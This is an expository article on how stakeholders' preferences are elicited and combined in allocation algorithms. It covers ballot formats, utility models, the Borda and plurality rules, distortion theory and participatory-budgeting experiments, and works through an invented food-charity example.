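# Asking stakeholders what an algorithm should prioritise: how much preference languages let people say, how hard they are to use, and how the answers are combined

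## What a preference language is, and how answers become a decision

Some algorithms decide who gets something scarce, such as a place at a popular school, a donated kidney or a van-load of surplus food. Whoever writes such an algorithm has to decide what it should favour, and one way to do that is to ask the people it affects. They answer in a fixed format, and a formula combines the answers. The approach comes from social choice theory, which studies how a group can reach a decision when its members disagree. School districts and transplant programmes have run such systems for decades. More recently, researchers have tried the approach on shift scheduling, food donation and public budgets.

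In an invented example, a bakery has forty loaves left over at closing time. A food charity can send them to a food pantry, a homeless shelter or an after-school club, and it wants its algorithm to choose as the people involved would. The charity is the *decision-maker* because it runs the algorithm and picks the questions and the rule for combining the answers. The *participants*, who answer the questions, are Ana, who drives for the charity, and Ben, who manages the bakery. The children at the club are stakeholders too, since the decision affects them, but nobody asks them.

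A *feature* is an attribute of an option that the algorithm can take into account. The charity uses three.

| | Drive from the bakery | Poverty rate in the neighbourhood | Weeks since last donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 10 minutes | 10% | 2 |
| Shelter | 20 minutes | 40% | 4 |
| Club | 50 minutes | 50% | 12 |

All three appear in the longer list that Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, drew up for a real food charity.

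*Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* (Robertson, Albiston and colleagues, 2023) defines a *preference language* as the things that participants may judge and the form in which they must judge them. The things may be the options themselves (pantry, shelter, club) or their features (drive, poverty, wait). *Elicitation* is asking the questions and recording the answers. *Aggregation* is the rule that turns everybody's answers into one decision.

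### One opinion in several formats

Ana would send the loaves to the shelter. The club is a close second, because its neighbourhood is poorer and it has waited longer, but the drive is long. The pantry is a distant third. But she would send hot meals to whichever place is nearest. Here is this opinion in the common formats.

| Format | Ana's answer |
|---|---|
| Full ranking | Shelter, club, pantry |
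| Approval | Shelter and club |
| Pairwise comparison | Shelter over club; club over pantry; shelter over pantry |
| Points for the options | Shelter 39, club 37, pantry 24 |
| Weights for the features | Short drive 40, poverty 40, long wait 20 |
| Free text | "The shelter, just ahead of the club. But hot food should go wherever is nearest." |

Ana's ranking shows the order of her preferences but not their strength. It would look the same if she strongly preferred the shelter and saw little difference between the other two. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) discusses a partial remedy, a ballot on which voters write one sign for a weak preference and another for a strong one. A ranking also leaves out the reasons, so the charity cannot tell whether she placed the club lower because of distance or need. Long lists are also hard to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's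 *Voting Methods* notes that ranking every candidate can be very demanding because voters struggle to distinguish between all of them.

With approval, stakeholders say only which options they find acceptable. This is quick, but Ana's answer doesn't show which option she likes best, and it depends on how good an option must be for her to call it acceptable.

In a pairwise comparison, a stakeholder chooses the better of two options. Three comparisons are enough to rank three organisations. Ten organisations make 45 possible pairs, though a well-chosen sequence needs fewer. The format is more useful when the options are hypothetical. The charity can invent pairs of organisations that differ in drive, poverty and wait, ask Ana to choose, and infer how she trades one feature against another. It can then apply what it learns to donations that nobody has seen yet. Each answer carries very little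 information, so the charity needs many of them to estimate how strong a preference is.

Stakeholders can use numbers to say how strongly they prefer something. Points for each option can show that someone rates the shelter and the club almost equally. Weights for the features also give the reasons for a preference and can be applied to new cases. But people may not be able to produce such numbers reliably, and *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* describes asking for precise values as often impractical.

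Only free text lets stakeholders state the exception about hot food. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), a paper on allotting university courses, similarly argues that free text lets students describe combinations of courses, or whole categories, without first committing to a reporting format. Free text may also feel easier. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants found open-ended feedback much less taxing than pairwise comparison. But a person or language model has to translate the text into rankings or numbers before a formula can combine the answers, and the translation can be wrong without the participant noticing.

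### From weights to a score

Suppose the charity has Ana's weights. The usual way to apply them is the *linear utility model*. Utility here means a number that stands for how good an option is in one person's judgement, and the model computes it by multiplying each feature value by its weight and adding up the results:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The features are measured in minutes, percentages and weeks, so the charity first puts each on a common scale, with 0 for the worst of the three organisations and 1 for the best. Ana counts a short drive, a poor neighbourhood and a long wait as good reasons to give. In that order, the pantry has the values 1, 0 and 0, the shelter 0.75, 0.75 and 0.2, and the club 0, 1 and 1. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the shelter scores 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.04 = 0.64, the club 0.60 and the pantry 0.40. Doubling all three weights would double every score and leave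 the ranking unchanged, so only the proportions between the weights matter.

Because of the rescaling, a weight of 0.4 on the drive is a judgement about the gap between 10 and 50 minutes, not about driving in general. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (updated 2024), stresses this point with the example of buying a family car. Safety is very important, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it does little to separate them. The guidance therefore has people weigh the "swing" from the worst option to the best. A participant who instead rates how important safety is in general gives a sincere answer, but the formula wrongly treats it as a judgement about that swing.

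The linear model also assumes that ten minutes' less driving is worth the same to Ana whether the trip takes twenty minutes or fifty, and that enough poverty can always make up for a long drive. It can't express exceptions, so her rule about hot food is left out unless the charity adds a feature for it or keeps a separate set of weights for hot meals.

### Estimating weights from choices

The charity can work out Ana's weights from her pairwise comparisons, without asking her to state them, because each answer rules some weights out. For example, if all three features counted equally, the club would score 0.67 and the shelter 0.57. Ana chose the shelter, so her weights cannot be equal. After a few dozen answers, the weights that are still possible are close together.

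That reasoning supposes that she never slips. In practice people hesitate over close calls, and may answer the same question differently on another day. A *random utility model* allows for this by adding a random term ε to the score:

U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + ε

Each time Ana compares two organisations, the model draws a fresh ε for each of them, and she picks whichever total comes out higher. In the version that Lee and colleagues used, named after Thurstone and Mosteller, the random terms follow the bell curve. The probability that she chooses x over y is then

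P(x over y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / s)

where s measures how much the difference between the two totals varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Take s to be 0.1. The shelter leads the club by 0.04, so Ana picks it about 66% of the time. It leads the pantry by 0.24, and she picks it about 99% of the time.

To estimate the weights, a computer starts from a guess, calculates how probable Ana's actual answers would be under that guess, and adjusts the weights in small steps until the answers are as probable as it can make them. Her inconsistency is useful because two options she wavers between must be close in her judgement. But the model cannot distinguish wavering from a rule that depends on information it lacks. For example, if the charity does not record which donations were hot, Ana's exception will look like carelessness.

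In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tested how well six weights could describe a person's preferences. They asked 26 people to compare hypothetical results of the American heart-transplant system, such as years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and miles travelled per heart. The weights fitted to each person's answers to about 40 questions correctly predicted 75.8% of the answers to ten further questions. Many of the wrong predictions were near-ties, and counting them as correct when the fitted scores were within 0.1 of agreeing with the participant raised the figure to 91.2%. Thirteen of the participants had also explained their choices in writing. Language models given these explanations and the earlier answers predicted at most 79.2% of these people's further answers,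 compared with 82.3% for the weights alone. Either the explanations held little that the weights had missed or the language models could not make use of it, and with thirteen people it is hard to say which.

Other formulas have done worse. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (Amster, Akirav and colleagues, 2025) tested the formulas that theorists assume when citizens vote on a public budget, most of which score a budget by how far it is from the voter's ideal. The choice of formula matters, because for a voter whose ideal split between three purposes is 50, 30 and 20, three standard formulas pick three different favourites from the same list of three compromises. In polls of Israeli voters, none of the five formulas tested consistently predicted what most participants chose. Many participants minded a cut more or less than an equal increase, or cared more about one purpose than another,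 and the usual distance formulas rule out both. The result does not count directly against the linear model, because these formulas are not weighted sums of features, but it does show that a formula can be standard in the theory and still describe few people.

### From two people's answers to one decision

Ben cares mostly about the drive, so he gives a short drive a weight of 0.8 and poverty and wait 0.1 each. These weights put the pantry first (0.80), the shelter second (0.70) and the club last (0.20). Ana ranks the shelter first, then the club, then the pantry. The charity needs a rule to combine the two rankings.

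Under the *Borda rule*, an option earns points for its place in each person's ranking. With three options, first place is worth two points, second place one and last place nothing.

| | From Ana | From Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Pantry | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Club | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loaves go to the shelter. In general, the Borda rule gives m − k points to the option in position k of a ranking of m options. If the charity had counted only first choices, the shelter and the pantry would have tied. The Borda rule also gives points for second places, and the shelter is the only organisation that neither participant ranks last. The result does not depend on how narrowly Ana preferred the shelter to the club, because rankings do not record that.

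The system that Lee and colleagues built turns each participant's answers into a set of weights. When a donation arrives, the system uses each person's weights to rank all the organisations that could take it, then merges the rankings with the Borda rule, so participants do not have to vote on every delivery. Zilberstein and colleagues merged at an earlier stage, averaging their participants' weights into one common set and scoring everything with that. For Ana and Ben, the average also favours the shelter, but the two methods can favour different organisations.

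Different rules can also pick different winners from the same rankings, so a decision-maker's choice of rule can determine who wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Candidate A has the most first places, with eight. Candidate B wins under the Borda rule, with 44 points to C's 38. Candidate C would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. Theorists have argued since the eighteenth century over whether B or C should win.

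### Expressiveness, burden and collectivism

Robertson and colleagues interviewed parents and school staff in two California districts and, based on those interviews, proposed three properties for judging a preference language.

*Expressiveness* is the range of needs that participants can communicate. The format limits it, but the list of features usually limits it more. If Ana knows that the shelter has no freezer but storage is not on the list, she cannot say so by ranking or weighting the listed features. Robertson and colleagues add that a language may be expressive for some people and not for others, since designers tend to include the problems they have met themselves. Expressiveness also depends on the level of the question. Zilberstein and colleagues object to asking which of two patients should get a heart, arguing that this confuses means and ends. They ask what the whole system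 should achieve and leave the means to an optimiser. Their participants can state a view on deaths per year, but not on a particular kind of patient unless one of the six features captures it.

*Burden* (Robertson and colleagues call it cost) is the time, knowledge and mental effort needed to answer. It includes learning about the options and, often, forming an opinion. The formulas above assume that Ana already has weights and that the questions reveal them. Robertson and colleagues doubt this. In their account, people construct their preferences in a particular social setting and revise them over time, so someone who has never thought about food distribution has more work to do than someone who drives the van every week.

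*Collectivism* is the extent to which adding up individual preferences can achieve the group's goals. If all the participants thought like Ben, the nearest pantry would win every evening and receive all the bread for the month, although no one had voted for that result because each vote concerned only one delivery. A feature such as weeks since the last donation lets each decision partly account for past deliveries, provided participants give it weight. Group goals are harder to achieve when people rank options for themselves, as parents do with schools, than when they judge how others should fare, as Ana and Ben do.

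Amster and colleagues, summing up earlier work on budget votes, report that simpler formats take less effort but capture coarser preferences. Even if participants will tolerate giving more detail, asking for it can add error. *Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots* (2026) describes one way this happens. Voters might go down a list and keep an option only if it is acceptable and better than everything above it. If Ana finds both the shelter and the club acceptable but prefers the shelter, she keeps only the shelter when it comes first, and both when the club comes first. She ranks the shelter top either way, but the rest of her ballot depends on the order of the list, so that order can change the result under any rule that uses the lower rankings.

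Burden also affects who answers. Zilberstein and colleagues excluded people who gave up on the heart-transplant survey, after 8.3 questions on average, so the weights they report come only from those who answered about forty. People who quit may have less time or know less about the subject. If they also want different things, a detailed language can describe the remaining participants precisely and still misrepresent the stakeholders as a whole.

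## What theory says a preference language can express and how many answers it needs

There are six ways to rank three organisations and 3,628,800 ways to rank ten. The number of rankings of m options is m!, or m × (m − 1) × … × 1. In the worst case, each pairwise comparison rules out at most half of the remaining rankings, so 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2,097,152 rankings. Guaranteeing a full ranking of ten organisations therefore takes at least 22 comparisons, however they are chosen.

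Describing options by their features still leaves a large number of them. With k yes/no features there are 2ᵏ combinations, so twenty features can describe over a million kinds of patient. If schools have unlimited room, n pupils can be assigned to s schools in sⁿ ways, which is a 70-digit number for 100 pupils and five schools. School districts avoid this problem by having each family rank schools for its own child, but a parent cannot use that ranking to say that she would accept a worse school if the neighbours' children went there too.

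In every usable language, therefore, people with different opinions can give the same answer. *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, by Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, treats a question with k possible answers as dividing all the utilities a person might have into k compartments. The participant says which compartment hers are in, which gives the decision-maker log₂ k bits of information. That is one bit for a yes/no question and about 22 for a full ranking of ten options. The designer has to use compartments but can choose which opinions share one.

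### What weights cannot say

Linear weights need only one number per feature, but they cannot express some ordinary opinions.

Suppose a participant is judging who should get a kidney. She counts every year of waiting in a patient's favour. She also cares whether a patient has any dependents, but not how many. Let v > 0 be the weight of a year's wait and w the weight of one dependent.

Suppose a computer fits a stakeholder's answers with a score that adds w points for each dependent a patient has and v points for each year the patient has waited, where both weights are positive. She prefers a patient with one dependent and no wait to a patient with no dependents who has waited four years, which requires w > 4v. She also prefers a patient with one dependent and a two-year wait to a patient with three dependents and no wait, which requires w + 2v > 3w, or v > w. No positive weights satisfy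 both conditions, so the computer will treat some of her answers as mistakes.

People interviewed about kidney allocation do use thresholds of this kind. A designer who knows about them can easily fix the problem by replacing the number of dependents with "has any dependents". The participant's first preference then still requires w > 4v, but her second requires only v > 0. Another participant, though, may care about the second child but not the third. Separate weights for the first, second and third dependent would suit both people, but would require estimating more numbers and asking more questions.

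Recoding one feature at a time does not help when the value of one feature depends on another, as in Ana's exception for hot food.

### Conditional preferences

A *CP-net* (conditional preference network) can express preferences that depend on other choices. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a dinner guest who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and who prefers white wine with fish soup but red wine with vegetable soup. Linear weights cannot express this, because the wine with the higher weight would be preferred with both soups.

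To build a CP-net, a participant goes through the features. For each, she names the other features that affect what she wants from it and then gives her order of preference for every case. Ana would say that her choice of recipient depends on the type of food:

| Type of food | Ana's order |
|---|---|
| Bread | Shelter, club, pantry |
| Hot meals | Pantry, shelter, club |

The tables stay small as long as each feature depends on only a few others. With ten yes/no features, each depending on at most two others, a participant fills in no more than 40 lines, whereas ranking all the combinations would mean putting 1,024 in order.

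Every statement in a CP-net carries the condition "all else being equal", so the language can express little about trade-offs. If Ana states only that she prefers short drives to long ones and poor neighbourhoods to rich ones, her answers don't determine whether she prefers a nearby pantry in a rich area or a distant club in a poor one. The charity needs help with exactly these choices. Weights settle them but leave out the preference about hot food, which a CP-net can express.

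The format can also commit people to preferences they never meant to express. The dinner guest's statements imply that she would rather have fish soup with the wrong wine than vegetable soup with the right one, a comparison nobody asked her to make. If she instead does not mind which soup she gets and only wants the wine to match, her wish becomes a contradiction in a CP-net. Fish with white would be as good as vegetable with white, which is worse than vegetable with red. Vegetable with red would be as good as fish with red, which is worse than fish with white. Fish with white would therefore be worse than itself. A non-expert would probably need help to notice the problem. Boutilier and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, treating soup and wine as a single feature.

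A computer can quickly find the best option in a CP-net by choosing the preferred value of each feature in turn, starting with the features that depend on no others. Comparing two given options can be much harder. According to *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012), comparison is NP-complete for one class of networks with yes/no features, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of features grows. This matters for aggregation because the Borda rule uses every option's position in each person's ranking.

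### Weighted goals and bids for bundles

With *weighted goals*, a participant writes down conditions and gives each a number. The score of an option is the sum of the numbers for the conditions it meets. Ana's opinion could look like this:

| Goal | Weight |
|---|---|
| The drive is under 30 minutes | 4 |
| The poverty rate is at least 40% | 4 |
| The last donation was at least 8 weeks ago | 2 |
| The food is hot and the drive is over 15 minutes | −10 |

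For bread, the shelter scores 8, the club 6 and the pantry 4. For hot meals, the pantry still scores 4, while the shelter drops to −2 and the club to −4. Both rankings are the ones she wants.

This language can state trade-offs and exceptions together. If participants may join conditions with "and", it can represent any utilities over yes/no features, but with ten features that may take as many as 1,024 goals. It is also hard for a non-expert to use. Ana has to turn "wherever is nearest" into a cut-off, and if two places lie within 15 minutes, the nearer one scores no higher for being nearer. She has to remember that weights add up, so two goals that describe nearly the same thing count double. She also has to choose a large enough penalty, because with −3 instead of −10 the shelter would score 5 and still get the hot meals.

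*Bidding languages* are for people who will receive several items and whose value for one item depends on which others they get. Auctions are the classic use. Say the shelter's freezer has room for frozen meals or frozen vegetables, but not both. In an XOR language, the shelter bids 60 points for the meals and 40 for the vegetables, and can win only one of its bids. In an OR language, it can win any bids that share no items, and their values add up, so the same two bids would wrongly give the pair a value of 100. OR bids work well for items that are worth more together, such as 10 points for pasta, 10 for sauce and 50 for both.

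XOR bids can express any values for bundles, but sometimes this takes a very large number of bids. If ten items are each worth something and their values add up, the shelter needs ten OR bids or 1,023 XOR bids, one for every possible bundle. Either way, it has to assign values to combinations it may never have received.

Many systems for dividing goods assume that this difficulty does not arise. *The Fairness Fair* (Hosseini, 2024) notes that the standard models treat a person's value for a bundle as the sum of the values of its items, and leave out any concern for what others receive. Ten numbers are then enough for ten items, but the shelter cannot mention its freezer and nobody can object that another organisation got nothing. Bids for bundles solve only the freezer problem, because they still describe only what the bidder receives.

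### What missing information can cost

Suppose 100 people vote on options A and B. Fifty-one of them value both at 0.5 and happen to list A first. The other 49 value B at 1 and A at 0. Majority rule picks A, with a total utility of 25.5, although B would have given 74.5, about 2.9 times as much.

*Distortion* is the largest ratio of this kind that can occur when a rule sees only people's answers and not their utilities:

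distortion = the maximum, over all possible utilities, of (total utility of the best option) / (total utility of the option that the rule picks)

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Procaccia and Rosenschein, and shows that the ratio can reach 3 when voters split evenly between two options. No rule that always picks a definite winner can prevent this, because the rankings are the same whichever half of the voters is indifferent.

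Most of the theory assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1. This limits the distortion of the *plurality rule*, which picks the option with the most first places. With n people and m options, the winner has at least n/m first places. Each person who ranks it first has one unit of utility to spread over m options, so it is worth at least 1/m to her. The winner's total utility is therefore at least n/m². No option can total more than n, so the distortion is at most m², or 100 with ten options. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no *deterministic* rule (one that doesn't involve chance) can improve on this order of growth if it uses only rankings.

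The Borda rule, which Lee and colleagues used for food donations, has no upper limit at all. Let three people rank four options. Each has a different favourite among A, B and C, and all of them put D second:

| Place | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | D | D | D |
| Third | B | C | A |
| Last | C | A | B |

D wins with six points to four for each of the others. If the three people care only about their favourites, D is worth nothing to them. But they would give the same rankings if they liked D almost as much as their favourites, and then D would easily be the best choice. The worst case doesn't show which situation is more common.

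*Randomised* rules draw the winner by lottery, and theorists judge them by the average total over many draws. Half the time, one simple rule picks an option with equal chance for each. The other half of the time, it gives an option 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third and so on, then draws a winner with chances proportional to the points. Its distortion grows roughly like √m, and no lottery based on rankings can achieve a slower rate of growth. For ten options, √m is about 3.2 and m² is 100, but neither is an exact guarantee because such bounds leave out constant factors. The lottery helps because no single set of utilities can make every draw turn out badly.

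Assumptions about where utilities come from affect the results more than the choice of rule does. In *metric* models, people and options have positions, as on a political map, and a person's distance from the winner measures how badly the result serves her. If Ana's position is close to Ben's, she cannot be far from an option that is close to him. With this restriction, a deterministic rule can keep the total distance within three times the minimum, however many options there are. The restriction is plausible for candidates with political programmes, but less obviously so for a pantry and a shelter.

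Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, assume instead that everybody's utilities are weighted sums of d features, with both weights and feature values scaled to add up to 1. The bounds on distortion then don't depend on the number of options. The best lottery has a distortion of about √d, and the best deterministic rule has one between d² and d³. This helps a charity that compares hundreds of possible recipients on three features, provided that people really think in weighted sums. The guarantee does not hold for the participant who only asks whether a patient has any dependents.

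The deterministic rule they propose also shows that a rule with a worst-case guarantee can discard a compromise. For each feature, it keeps the option that has the most of it, and people vote among the options kept. The charity would keep the pantry for having the shortest drive and the club for having the highest poverty and longest wait. It would drop the shelter, the compromise that neither Ana nor Ben ranks last.

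### How much better decisions get when people say more

Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, optimised the question put to voters and studied how many bits each person must send for a given distortion. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, kept the rankings, added a few questions about exact utilities, and counted how many such questions are needed for a given distortion. The table gives the main results for deterministic rules, again without constant factors.

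| What each person reports | Distortion with m options |
|---|---|
| Her favourite | m² |
| A full ranking | m² |
| A ranking and the utility of one option | m |
| A ranking and the utilities of about log m options | √m |
| A ranking and the utilities of about (log m)² options | A constant |
| Rough utilities for her top options, using about m/d bits | d |

In the worst case, asking people for a full ranking is no better than asking them to name a favourite, even though it takes far more work. A little information about how strongly people prefer their favourite helps much more. In the vote between A and B, the answers to one extra question ("how much is your favourite worth to you?") would have shown that 51 people value A at 0.5 and 49 value B at 1. Because each person's values for the two options add up to 1, those answers are enough to work out every value, and B wins.

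The last row comes from a ballot on which people give approximate utilities for only their most preferred options. Mandal and colleagues proved that no fixed question does better, apart from slowly growing factors, so people must send about twice as many bits to halve the distortion. If the decision-maker draws the question at random and puts it to everyone, about m/d³ bits are enough. In their direct comparison of formats, rankings take about m log m bits and leave a distortion of about √m even with a lottery, while rough utilities need slightly fewer bits and reduce the distortion to a constant.

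Asking different people different questions can further reduce the amount of information needed. With suitable questions, the total number of bits need not grow with the number of voters, because a random sample can represent the rest. A deterministic procedure can't rely on a sample in this way, because if most voters have said nothing about a pair of candidates, they may all prefer the one that loses. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) proves that, in the metric model, a deterministic procedure needs at least 2n/(α + 1) bits from n voters to achieve a distortion of α. For α = 3, that is one bit for every two voters.

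Extra questions do not always help as much. *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026) studies matching between two groups who rank each other, such as hospitals and trainee doctors, so that no pair would rather leave their partners for each other. Asking each person one question about utility reduces the distortion to 2. Getting very close to the best possible total utility can require more questions per person as the groups grow.

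### Ballots for public budgets

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects a city should fund. *Preference Elicitation for Participatory Budgeting* (Benadè, Nath and colleagues, 2021) compares ballots by their distortion. It explains the ballots by having voters imagine dividing 1,000 points among the projects.

- On a knapsack ballot, a voter picks the set of projects she likes best that fits the budget.
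- She can rank projects by value, meaning by points.
- She can rank them by value for money, meaning by points divided by cost.
- On a threshold approval ballot, she ticks every project that would get at least a certain number of points, say 100.

For each ballot they worked out the distortion under the best possible rule, with m the number of projects and constant factors left out.

| Ballot | With a lottery | Without a lottery |
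|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | m | About 2ᵐ |
| Ranking by value | About √m | m² |
| Ranking by value for money | About √m | No limit |
| Threshold approval, fixed threshold | At least √m | m² at a threshold of 1/m; no limit above 1/(m − 1) |
| Threshold approval, threshold drawn at random | At most (log m)² | Not studied |

In the worst case, knapsack ballots do no better than ignoring the ballots and funding one project at random, which also has a distortion of m. Suppose ten projects each cost the entire budget and each appears on 100 of 1,000 ballots. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 100 people who chose the park could value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 900 value the park and their own choice at 0.5 each and the rest at 0. The park's total value is then 550 and every other project's is 50, but nobody could tell this from the ballots.

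Ranking by value for money fails in a different way. Suppose the budget is $100,000, a bench costs $1,000, a library costs $100,000, and everyone ranks the bench first per dollar. People would give this ranking if they valued the library 99 times as much as the bench, in which case funding the bench would be a bad mistake, but also if they didn't want the library at all. The possible mistake grows without limit as the bench gets cheaper.

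How well a threshold ballot works depends on the threshold. If each voter divides 1,000 points among ten projects, a threshold of 100 points ensures that everyone ticks at least one project. At 112 points, a voter who spreads her points evenly over nine projects gives each about 111 and hands in a blank ballot. If everyone does so, the rule may fund the tenth project, which nobody wants. Drawing the threshold at random works better because no fixed pattern of utilities goes undetected at every threshold. A more recent paper, *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026), lets voters report on several thresholds at once, each a fixed fraction of the one before. Its rules identify the two thresholds that each utility falls between and use the lower one as its value.

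Benadè and colleagues also measured average results, using votes on ten projects from Boston's budget elections of 2015 and 2016. For groups of five to ten voters, they drew random utilities that fitted the actual ballots and compared the total utility each method achieved with the best possible total. The deterministic rules that minimise distortion lost only 2–3%, and threshold approval lost least. Value-for-money rankings had similarly small losses, although their distortion has no limit in the worst case. So the theorems are a poor guide to ordinary performance. However, the utilities were simulated, and the threshold had been tuned on other data from the same elections, which the researchers acknowledge probably gave threshold approval an edge.

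The case against the knapsack ballot also depends on what counts as utility. Goel and colleagues, who proposed the ballot, proved that it maximises total utility when used with a simple rule. In their model, a voter's utility is roughly the overlap between the funded projects and her own selection. Benadè and colleagues object that she may well value a project that did not fit into her budget. Goel and colleagues also defend the format in *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) for advantages that distortion does not measure: it is more transparent than value-for-money comparisons, protects better against strategic voting and extends to budgets with revenues and deficits.

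It also doesn't measure how hard a ballot is to fill in. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023) notes that knapsack votes and value-for-money rankings require voters to know the budget or the costs. Benadè and colleagues guess that threshold approval is easier than a knapsack vote but leave the question to experiments with people, which others have since run. They also found that city officials were hesitant to use lotteries, and threshold approval loses its clear theoretical lead over rankings if no lottery is used.

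### Fixed utilities, equal totals and accurate answers

All these comparisons assume that a person has the same utilities whichever ballot she fills in. If the ballot changes what she wants, there is no common standard for comparing ballots. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), a white paper on digital democracy by researchers from several disciplines, questions, as Robertson and colleagues do, whether people always have preferences before they are asked. It predicts that approval ballots, for example, will encourage people to think in terms of yes and no. Hosseini adds that changing how a question describes the same outcomes can reverse a preference. It is not obvious how distortion could account for this. One could define utility as what a person would want after careful thought, but the answer she gives on the day may then reflect a different set of utilities.

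Assuming that everyone's utilities add up to the same total is closer to a moral principle. Mandal and colleagues compare it to "one voter, one vote", and Benadè and colleagues adopt it for fairness. It stops participants from gaining influence by claiming enormous utilities. But if someone cares about only one option, that option gets a 1 whether they like it slightly or their livelihood depends on it. The assumption remains standard, as in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026), partly because few guarantees are possible without some restriction of this sort. Ge and colleagues point out that, with no assumptions at all, every deterministic rule based on rankings has unlimited distortion, and with many voters the best lottery gives every option the same chance. Amanatidis and colleagues get results without equal totals by asking people about exact utilities, but they note that people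 must answer accurately.

Recent work drops the assumption of accurate answers, and the surprise is that errors can help. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, build on a 2025 model by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 and need not have equal totals. People rank options as in the random utility model, but with another curve in place of the bell curve:

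P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where a larger β means fewer errors. With β = 5, a voter who values B at 1 and A at 0 puts B first 99.3% of the time, and an indifferent voter does so half the time. In the vote between A and B, the 51 indifferent people now split evenly. B can expect about 74 votes out of 100 and wins comfortably. As with Ana's wavering, the errors show which choices are close.

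Under this model the Borda rule's distortion is limited. With β = 5 and a very large number of voters, it is at most 5.1, however many options there are. The same bound holds for the Copeland rule, which picks the option that wins the most two-way contests. Plurality does much worse because it uses only first places. With β = 5 and 150 options, its distortion can exceed 70. This is nearly the opposite of the older theory, where plurality was as good as a deterministic rule could be and Borda's distortion was unlimited. Which rule a decision-maker should prefer therefore depends heavily on how people make mistakes.

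For that reason, the new bounds should also be treated with some caution. They hold only if voters' errors are independent and, when a voter is indifferent, equally likely in either direction. If the 51 indifferent people all list A first because it is printed at the top of the ballot, A wins as before. The bounds also don't cover small panels, because chance errors may not cancel out in them.

Effort is harder to fit into the theory than error. Alipour and Goyal's model has no term for it, and the number of bits in an answer is a poor measure of it. Naming a favourite among 1,000 options takes only ten bits, but a participant may have to read 1,000 descriptions first. The random questions that need only m/d³ bits rely on methods for compressing streams of data, and each short answer has to be calculated from the person's whole list of utilities. A computer that already had the list could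 answer at once, but Ana would first have to work out the list, which is the work a short question is supposed to spare her.

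## Experiments comparing ways of asking

Researchers measure how much work each format takes by showing people the same options in different formats, timing them, checking their answers for errors and asking how the task felt. Many of these experiments concern public budgets, where cities already use several kinds of ballot.

### Budget ballots in controlled experiments

*Efficiency and Usability of Participatory Budgeting Methods* (Benadè, Itzhak and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with more than 1,200 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants imagined being stranded on a desert island with a budget of $65 and ten items to choose from, such as water, a map and a pistol. The researchers avoided real city projects because someone's interest in a new park depends on the parks their city already has.

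The researchers randomly assigned 720 people to one of six formats. Five were ballots: knapsack, the two kinds of ranking, threshold approval (with a threshold of 10 points out of 100) and *k-approval*. In k-approval, the most common ballot in real budget votes, people tick up to k options, in this case five. The sixth group divided 100 points among the items, and the researchers treated those points as utilities.

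To test the resulting decisions, the researchers took 60 ballots of one kind, applied the rule that minimises distortion, and scored the chosen items using points given by 60 other people. The third column of the table shows how far the total score fell short of that of the best affordable set. A further 500 participants gave the ratings in the last column.

| Format | Average time to vote | Shortfall in total utility | How well it seemed to capture preferences |
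|---|---|---|---|
| Up to five approvals | 45 seconds | At most 0.5% | Among the worst |
| Threshold approval | Under 96 seconds | Between 0.5% and 8% | Among the worst |
| Knapsack | About 70 seconds | Between 0.5% and 8% | In between |
| Ranking by value | About 70 seconds | 8% | Best |
| Ranking by value for money | Almost 3 minutes | At most 0.5% | Fairly well |
| 100 points | 96 seconds | Used as the standard | Not compared |

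Voters found ranking by value the most expressive format, yet it led to the worst decisions. Approval led to nearly perfect decisions, although voters found it inexpressive. Benadè and colleagues conclude that what voters feel is important to express can differ from the information a rule needs. But the 8% shortfall came from combining rankings with one particular rule, which guards against the worst utilities consistent with the ballots. Cities use simpler rules, which the study did not test.

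The 500 further participants filled in a ballot and also divided 100 points. Half did the ballot first and half did the points first. More than half of the approval ballots matched the same person's points exactly, as did over a third of the knapsack ballots. Rankings matched much less often. Requiring an exact match puts rankings at a disadvantage, because someone who swaps only the ninth and tenth items counts as inconsistent. There are also over 3.6 million ways to rank ten items, compared with 252 ways to tick five of them. The researchers doubt that the number of possible answers explains the gap, since knapsack voters also face many possible selections and did well. But ten items allow at most 1,024 selections, so knapsack ballots and rankings are not really comparable.

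The list of items also made the knapsack ballot easy. By participants' average points, the best affordable set was the seven cheapest items, so people only had to leave out the coat, the sunglasses and the pistol. Water, by far the most popular item, cost $3. A city ballot is harder when the project that people want most would use up half the budget.

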